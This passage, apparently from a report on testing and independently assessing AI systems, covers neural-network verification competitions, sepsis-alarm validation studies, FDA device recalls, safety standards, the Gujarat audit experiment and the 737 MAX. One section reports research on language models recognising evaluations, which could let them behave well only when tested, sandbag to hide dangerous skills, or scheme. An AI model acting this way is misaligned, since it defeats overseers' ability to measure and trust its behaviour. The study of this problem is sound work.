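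Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, keeps only a lowest and highest value for each number. Both *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* lie between −2 and 2, so the output lies between −1 and 7. The lower bound is negative, so this doesn't prove the property. The bound is too loose because *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* can't both be −2. A tighter method called CROWN writes each bound as a formula in the original inputs. *b* then cancels out and the output is 2*a* + 3, which lies between 1 and 5, so the property is proved.

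Real networks also contain nonlinear units, most often ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. CROWN bounds the output of each such unit between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input *x* lies between −1 and 3, for instance, the upper line is ¾(*x* + 1), which meets the true output at both ends and lies above it in between. The region between the lines includes outputs that the unit can never produce, and the resulting looseness can build up from layer to layer. When the final bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into one case where *x* is negative and another where it is positive, so that the unit is linear in each. The verifier then calculates new bounds for both cases and keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. This procedure, called branch and bound, can take exponentially long in the worst case.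 Verifiers that never split are faster but often return "unknown".

The latest annual competition shows how far this gets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Its results on six sets of problems were:

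| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

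The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger transformer, yet the winner solved all the VGG16 problems, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers have two or three layers, but their attention mechanism is much harder to bound with linear functions. The transformer problem set also excluded everything that a basic method could prove easily.

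One classifier in the competition, trained so that verifiers could prove properties of it, gives the right answer for 83.5% of test images. The verification tool proved that small changes to the image cannot alter the answer for 66% of them, and it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%.

Memory is another limit, because the standard tools need the network's weights and the bound formulas to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two processors. One method roughly halved peak memory but made the bounds far looser in deeper networks. The other kept the bounds identical and reduced memory use by 34–39% on wide networks.

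Verifying large language models is mostly impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. Verification becomes practical only if someone can describe the permitted inputs compactly, for instance with a grammar. The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid this problem. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the tiny network that takes those numbers as input, not the language model itself.

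Verifiers are software and have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate gave 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

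The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for a claim that a property holds. Unless they know the answer in advance, they learn that such a claim is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool does, the false claim gets full marks. This could happen because several tools use the same methods, and two of them use the same software library. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

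Even a correct proof is about a mathematical description of the network. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that, for software in general, such a description may not match the product or its surroundings. In the competition, two programs running the same network can give different results for an input very close to the boundary between two answers, just because of rounding.

### How passing results mislead

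Leakage is the simplest way to get a good score from a bad system. It happens when information from the test finds its way into training. Suppose that the company divided its records by admission rather than by patient, and that 150 of the 400 sepsis cases in the middle age group belong to people whose earlier admissions it used for training. The alarm missed 3 of those 150 and 49 of the other 250. Its miss rate for new patients is therefore 19.6%, not 13%, and it should have failed in this group as well. Splitting the records by patient prevents this. With language models, leakage is harder to rule out, because a model that learned from web pages may have read a public test together with its answers. (Some models also recognise that they are being tested, a problem for the next section.)

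Repeated use of one test set has a similar effect, even if nobody copies an answer. After the alarm fails in the oldest group, the company will retrain it and ask for another test. Suppose the company makes 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of exactly 20% and about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be more than half. Versions of one alarm tend to miss the same patients, which lowers that chance, but the company raises it again if it studies those patients and adjusts the alarm to catch them. The hospital should use fresh records for each attempt. If it cannot, it should at least limit the number of attempts and report that number.

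The verification competition has this weakness in a mild form. It reuses many problem sets from earlier years, and developers may tune their tools for each set. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 sets in the main track, one of them with outside collaborators. This is all public, and the organisers want to reduce tuning in future. But the tools will probably do somewhat worse on a new network than on the competition's problems.

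A larger sample does not correct for wrong labels. Suppose the panel overlooked 40 patients over 75 who had sepsis without a fever, and the alarm missed them too. The true miss rate in that age group is then 118 out of 440, or 27%. Reading ten times as many records in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. For rare failures, the oracle has to be more reliable than the system. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test of 30,000 cases contains about 30 wrong labels. A perfect system would then appear to fail about 30 times, and a system that had learned the labellers' mistakes would appear to make no errors.

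The rule for judging answers can also be flawed. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny margin. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. This year's rules require the input to obey the limits exactly.

A test can also leave out the cases that would reveal a fault. The people who built the vision transformer problem set removed nearly every property for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties in the set, 77 more than the winner. This could be a real advance, but a tool that answered "proved" every time would have scored just as well. On a different set, which contained eight false properties, ACT got seven of the eight wrong.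 Two other problem sets include false properties on purpose, a kind of seeded fault that a later section discusses.

Specifications leave things out in the same way. One problem set concerns cameras on indoor robots. Each of its 100 properties is that a network still recognises an object after the camera moves or turns slightly, and the winning tool proved 93 of them. The set works for comparing tools, but its camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot that rolls over a door sill may move its camera by a centimetre, a thousand times as far.

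## Validating a system for the use it is meant for

Someone has to try the robot in the building where it will work to find out how it handles the door sill. An evaluator can validate a system in steps, first describing the intended use, then testing the system on data from places that took no part in its development, running it silently beside current practice, comparing outcomes with and without it in a controlled trial, and continuing to measure after release. Each step can reveal problems that the earlier ones cannot. Sepsis alarms make a good example because researchers have studied them at every step.

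### Describing the use

The description should say who will use the system, where, and which decision its output is meant to change, because these details determine which test results matter. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a sepsis alarm that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version at four US health systems. If a hospital uses the alarm to find patients who will develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff must deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. The figure falls to 4 to 8 for a watchlist of patients who may develop sepsis at some point in their stay, so the watchlist may be practical even if the urgent alerts are not.

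A sepsis alarm's measured performance also depends on which patients a study includes. Most studies of these alarms report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for the second version in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. But 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and many of them were presumably easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is more informative for a hospital that wants an alarm for inpatients.

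### External validation and the first Epic model

External validation tests a model on data from sites that took no part in its development. It can show whether the model depends on local habits, such as how staff order tests or record diagnoses. Testing on held-back records from the development sites can miss this dependence because those records reflect the same habits.

Epic released the first version of its alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company had built it from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

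Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, which had not supplied data for the model. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUROC was only 0.63. The alarm flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of those patients antibiotics promptly. The alarm identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

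In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat an infection could raise the score. The invented alarm that waited for a blood culture had a similar fault.

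Singh said that the two groups had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. A hospital buys an alarm to learn of sepsis before its doctors suspect it, so the Michigan definition was closer to the intended use. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the alarm would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. It would not have changed the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

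In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much timing mattered. They calculated the first version's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
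| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did slightly worse than chance on the scores that could have given clinicians new information. Some of the drop may simply be because the model has less data about a patient early in a stay. Still, the developer, the buyer and the Michigan researchers could each have quoted an accurate figure for the same model and disagreed completely about whether it worked.

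*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, in line with the Michigan result, although performance varied greatly between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

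Epic released the second version in 2022. By then the company had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, as *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review reported. Hospitals can tune the new model to their past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions on the same 227,091 hospital encounters. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. This time the outside results were in line with the developer's figure of 0.83 to 0.86. All four health systems had tuned the second version, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning.

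The improved alarm still produces many false alerts. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that target ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The results also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

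### Running the system silently

In a silent run, the system scores live patients but staff don't see the scores. It can use only the data available at the time of scoring, whereas old records may include entries that staff added or corrected later. The hospital can also count the alerts its nurses would have received.

Running the alarm silently prevents it from influencing its own test. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured the second version after their hospitals had switched it on. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have been counted as correct because of the orders they prompted. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, which is easier before hospitals depend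 on the alerts, as these already did.

Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham for almost six months in 2024, covering 198,494 encounters. They judged the same scores by three common definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 by the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 by the consensus definition and 0.85 by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A hospital can therefore change an alarm's apparent accuracy considerably by changing which definition it uses as the oracle. The consensus definition also requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Discharge codes have a similar gap because they leave out sepsis that nobody recorded.

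When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, the second version's performance by the consensus definition stayed about the same, unlike the first version's. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the alarm would have flagged 21% of encounters, or about nine for each case of sepsis.

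*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) questions the usual way of calculating these figures, using a silent run at three Boston-area hospitals. Researchers normally give each patient one score, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. A version of this method gave an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. But nurses receive alerts hour by hour. When Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

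They also simulated muting a patient's alarm for eight hours after it sounds, a common remedy for excessive alerts. The AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alert early in the stay can silence the alarm just as the patient begins to develop sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues, however, recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. The Boston hospitals had not tuned the model, and tuning might have improved all their figures. A hospital that intends to mute alerts should include muting in its silent run.

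### Trials of outcomes

A silent run can't show whether nurses would answer the alarm, or whether patients would be better off if they did. For that, the hospital needs a controlled trial, which assigns some patients to care with the alarm and others to care without it, preferably at random. If the same nurses treat both groups, what they learn from the alarm may affect how they treat everyone, so it can be better to randomise whole wards. Trials that count deaths also need many patients. (The section on two-person checks describes outcome trials in breast screening.)

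MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of the first version of Epic's model in its emergency department. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. This is surprising given how badly the model did at Michigan, but the MetroHealth alert went to pharmacists as well as clinicians, which may have sped up treatment even when a doctor already suspected the problem. The result shows that a low AUROC alone isn't enough to judge whether an alarm is useful. It doesn't show that the model would help on Michigan's wards, because the trial tested the alert together with the staff's response to it, in one department of one hospital.

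Comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces an alarm is cheaper but much less reliable. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study, of Epic's model, which reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. They warn that staff may have started to notice milder cases. Suppose a hospital used to record 100 cases of sepsis a year, with 20 deaths. After a campaign about sepsis, it also records 50 mild cases that it would previously have missed, with one death among them. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, even though no lives have been saved.

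*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of all kinds of alerts, including ones that don't use AI. The risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. This suggests that sepsis alerts can work, but a hospital can't use the average to justify a particular product.

### Medical devices without clinical validation

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market without a trial of patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the count in its title. These devices usually take the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the device prospectively on patients, and the older device may have entered the market the same way.

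Many devices lack even a study of clinical accuracy. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The public documents described a clinical performance study for 505, indicated that there was none for 218, and gave no information for the other 180.

Devices without such a study seem more likely to be recalled. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices with no study and 2.6% of those with one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause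 was diagnostic or measurement error. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation.

It is unclear how much of this is due to missing validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for this and other differences, they estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

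Recalls are also a poor measure of whether devices help patients. Manufacturers recall products when someone notices a fault, so an alarm that works as designed but always sounds after the doctor has acted would probably stay on sale.

### Models that recognise a test

Epic's alarm turns clinical data into a score and cannot distinguish a trial from routine use, but a general-purpose language model may be able to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. A model with this capability might behave well only when it detects a test. It could also deliberately underperform, for example to hide a dangerous skill, or behave recklessly because it treats the test as unreal.

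Li and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether a user or an evaluator would benefit from the exchange. The models' AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Given a random test record and a random real one, Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model in the study from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and models released since then are probably at least as good.

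They also summarise measurements from 2025. Needham and colleagues obtained AUROCs of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 when the models worked as agents. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, which means secretly working against its instructions, and saw it reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Models that don't reason in writing said such things less than 1% of the time, but they may recognise a test without mentioning it.

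*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models instead of asking them questions. A simple classifier trained on that activity separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The classifier might only be detecting a difference in writing style, which would not mean that a model treats the two kinds of prompt differently. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered internal signals of this kind and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

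These figures don't show how often models change their behaviour in practice, because Li and colleagues asked their models directly, and a model may never consider the question unprompted. In a separate experiment, six models also made the opposite mistake, classing real coding sessions as tests in about half their answers. A model that suspects a test during real work may be more careful, or it may delete a customer's files because it thinks they are fake.

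An evaluator can still learn a lot from a test that the model recognises as a test. If the model writes a working computer virus, it has the skill, even if it recognised the test. If it refuses, the evaluator knows that it can refuse, but not how often it will refuse in use. A low score on a dangerous skill is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have performed below its ability. Misbehaviour in a simulation is a good reason to investigate, but it may be more or less frequent elsewhere.

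Li and colleagues want evaluators to report how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Comparing behaviour on the most and least recognisable cases would also help. If a model follows safety rules in 99% of the obvious tests and 90% of the others, the 90% figure is probably the better guide to real use. Silent running also makes a test harder to recognise. A language model that summarises today's patient records receives the same material whether or not anyone will read the summary, as long as the hospital doesn't change the model's instructions for the trial.

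### When a result expires

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly a validation result can go out of date. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses received 43% more alerts even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

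The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been as accurate as before. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Nobody had validated the alarm on such patients, or in hospitals where staff had so little time. Because the software had not changed, a rule that requires a new assessment only when a provider modifies its system, such as the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications, would not have triggered one.

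A hospital could agree on its triggers in advance:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new site or group of patients | The accuracy test on local records, and the choice of threshold |
| A new model version, or retraining | The accuracy test on fresh records, then a silent run |
| A change in who receives alerts, how long muting lasts or how fast the laboratory works | Measurements of response times and treatment on the wards |
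| A sudden change in the number of alerts | A review of recent cases, with the alarm paused if necessary |
| A new definition of the condition | The accuracy test, using the new definition as the oracle |

The number of alerts is a useful early warning because the hospital can count them every day without knowing who had sepsis. But the total may stay the same if the alarm starts to miss elderly patients and raises more false alarms for young ones. The hospital should also repeat the accuracy test on a fixed date, even if nothing seems to have changed.

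Repeating the test gets harder once the alarm is in use, because a successful alarm changes the records. If a nurse responds early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. An alarm that prevents many cases could therefore look less accurate every year, and a company that retrained it on those records would train it not to flag patients like those it had helped. The hospital can partly avoid this by asking doctors to review a sample of alerts and judge whether early treatment was justified. Hiding the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients would give cleaner data, but would be hard to defend if a trial has already shown that the alerts save lives.

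## Choosing an independent assessor

Who carries out these tests affects which faults are found. The sepsis alarm's maker knows the model best but loses sales if it fails. The hospital's staff know the wards, but some may have argued for buying the alarm. An outsider has less at stake but needs access to the system and time to learn how it works. Outsiders also differ in how far the maker can influence them, so engineering standards divide independence into parts.

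### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

Technically independent assessors had no part in building the system, and they work out for themselves what problem it should solve. Preferably, they also use their own tools. If a separate version of a tool such as a compiler would cost too much, they may share the builder's, but they have to test it first because a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the system. An assessor of a sepsis alarm who uses the alarm company's program for dating the onset of sepsis gives up some technical independence, even if the company has no other influence over the work.

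Managerial independence means that the assessors belong to an organisation separate from the builders and from whoever manages the project. The assessors choose what to examine, how and when, and they report their findings without asking the builder's permission. An assessor would lack this independence if, for example, the alarm company could remove the cancer ward from the assessment.

Financial independence means that someone other than the builder controls the assessor's budget. Otherwise the builder could end an awkward investigation by moving the money elsewhere, without disputing any findings.

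An annex to the standard describes five common arrangements. In "classical" independent verification and validation, the assessor has all three kinds of independence in full. This is the usual choice where a failure could kill people. In the "modified" form, the main contractor manages the assessor, which weakens managerial independence. "Integrated" assessors work alongside the developers, which gives the developers faster feedback, but the developers may pass their assumptions on to the assessors. "Internal" assessors belong to the builder's organisation. "Embedded" assessors work next to the developers under the same managers, so they have minimal independence.

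### More independence for greater harm

IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The more risk the function has to remove, the higher the level. The standard also sets the minimum independence of the people who assess whether the function is safe. At SIL 1, one person who was not responsible for the work is enough. At SIL 2, one such person may be enough, but a separate department should do the assessment if the design is new or complicated, or if the company has little experience with similar designs. At SIL 3, a separate department is the minimum, and the same conditions call for a separate organisation. At SIL 4, a separate organisation must do the assessment.

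ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D. It does not require a functional safety assessment at level A, and recommends one at level B by someone other than the person who did the work. At level C the assessor must come from outside the team and report to a different immediate superior. At level D the assessor can still work for the carmaker, but must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

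DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, instead varies how many objectives need an independent check. At level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, 30 of 71 objectives need one. The numbers fall to 18 of 69 at level B, 5 of 62 at level C and 2 of 26 at level D. But for verification, a check counts as independent if a suitable tool or anyone other than the item's developer does it, so a close colleague of the developer qualifies.

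All three standards depend on an earlier judgement of how much harm a failure could do. If the builder makes that judgement and underestimates the harm, the system also gets a less independent assessor. The standards also grade people's positions in an organisation, not the way they reason, so an assessor from a separate organisation can still make the builder's mistakes. (A later section calculates how much this reduces the value of a second check.)

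### Four kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Access | Expertise | Cost | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team inside the builder | Code, data and staff, from the start of the project | Knows the product well | Salaries | Depends on the builder for pay and promotion |
| Firm hired by the builder | Whatever the contract allows | Varies widely, but may have seen many similar systems | A fee, plus the builder's time | Wants the builder to hire it again |
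| Government tester | Whatever a law or agreement allows | Can draw on secret information, but may struggle to match industry pay | Paid by taxpayers | Ministers may want the industry, or their own project, to succeed |
| Body assigned by a regulator | Whatever the law compels the builder to provide | Depends on who is in the pool | A fee, plus the cost of running the scheme | Little reason to please the builder, but perhaps little reason to work hard |

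An internal team can object to a design while it is still easy to change. The sepsis-alarm company's own testers could have questioned the blood-culture order before anyone trained the model on it, whereas an outside firm would probably have arrived a year later. An internal team can also be the hospital's own. Its data scientists have no financial tie to the alarm company, and they already have the patients' records.

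Organisations can hire an outside firm to assess their AI systems without waiting for a new law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the UK's AI assurance market at more than 524 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024, although third-party specialists make up only a small part of it.

A buyer should check what the firm agreed to examine. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns that a firm should not judge safety controls it helped to design, and that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). For the sepsis alarm, the hospital could ask to see the contract and check whether the firm was free to test any ward and to publish a bad result.

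Governments can ask for access that a commercial firm would not get. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed voluntary agreements with several developers that let it examine models before release, according to EY. In June an executive order set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems for national security risks, lasting up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). A month may be enough to find out whether a model can help to build a weapon, but it is too short to show whether nurses keep answering an alarm, which the order was not meant to examine.

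Secrecy also makes government tests less useful to everyone else. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of AI policy advocates sent to the president, objected that the framework for these reviews was confidential. There are good reasons to hide the details of a test for bioweapons skills, but less reason to hide who does the testing and what happens after a failure.

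Regulators rarely assign the assessor. Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can usually choose one, so the notified body resembles a hired firm with an official licence. The best evidence on what changes when a regulator chooses the assessor comes from pollution audits of factories in western India.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

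They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The control group carried on as before. In the other group, the experiment changed three things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

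Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The technicians' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had simply measured badly.

The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully on the factories that had not chosen them. Their skill and equipment were the same, so the difference must have come from the incentives.

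The factories also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, this reduction would move a factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had reason to fear the regulator would close them down.

A simple calculation shows why the three changes work well together. Suppose that a false pass brings an auditor *G* in future business, and that the auditor loses *L* if someone exposes it, which happens with probability *q*. Considering only money, the false pass is worth it when

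*G* > *qL*.

As an invented example, suppose that keeping a client is worth 100,000 rupees to an auditor (*G*) and that only one false report in 50 is discovered. The penalty would have to exceed 5 million rupees to deter the auditor. If technicians repeat the measurements behind one report in five and expose every false one they check, a penalty above 500,000 rupees is enough. Random assignment and central payment reduce *G*, because a factory can no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The experiment could not fully separate the effects of the different changes, so a regulator that copied only the cheapest one might see much less improvement.

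Some of this should carry over to AI. Assessors of AI systems also want to be rehired, and a regulator could assign them and pay them from a common fund. Repeating their measurements may be easier than in Gujarat, because smoke changes from day to day, while a second assessor can rerun the same tests on a stored copy of the model.

The largest difference is that the Gujarat auditors probably knew the right answer and chose not to report it, whereas an AI assessor often doesn't know it. Epic and the University of Michigan disagreed about a sepsis alarm because they defined sepsis differently, and paying either of them from a central fund would not have settled the disagreement. Rerunning a test also doesn't help if the test leaves out the cases that matter.

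Another difficulty is that random assignment works best with many similar products and many assessors who can test any of them. Hiring software, credit scoring and perhaps hospital alarms could meet these conditions. Only a handful of developers make the most advanced general-purpose models, and not many more evaluators are able to test them. Most of these evaluators specialise, so a random draw could send an expert on hacking to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. A regulator could draw at random from the specialists in each subject, but with only two or three in each, a developer would soon know them all.

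The regulator in Gujarat could also shut a factory. A truthful report to a regulator with no such power may change very little.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft certification relies heavily on assessors who are not independent of the builder. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work while they remain on the company's payroll. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

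Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, a false reading from that sensor triggered the software repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, from September 2020, describes pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful late in the design process, and key FAA staff did not understand the change.

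These were failures of managerial and financial independence. There was also a technical failure, which better-protected employees might have made too. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. Boeing therefore rated such a fault in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which made it easier to justify using one sensor. The FAA accepted the assumption about pilots, which was in line with its own guidance.

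There was evidence against it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. The simulator tests behind the safety assessment were also too simple. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that they reproduced the movement of the tail but not the failed sensor that could cause it. On the real flights the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and gave the pilots conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, so they had several alarms to interpret at once.

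The assumption remained in place after the first crash, when the FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure. The agency estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In the second crash, the pilots followed part of the procedure by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, but then could not turn the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying.

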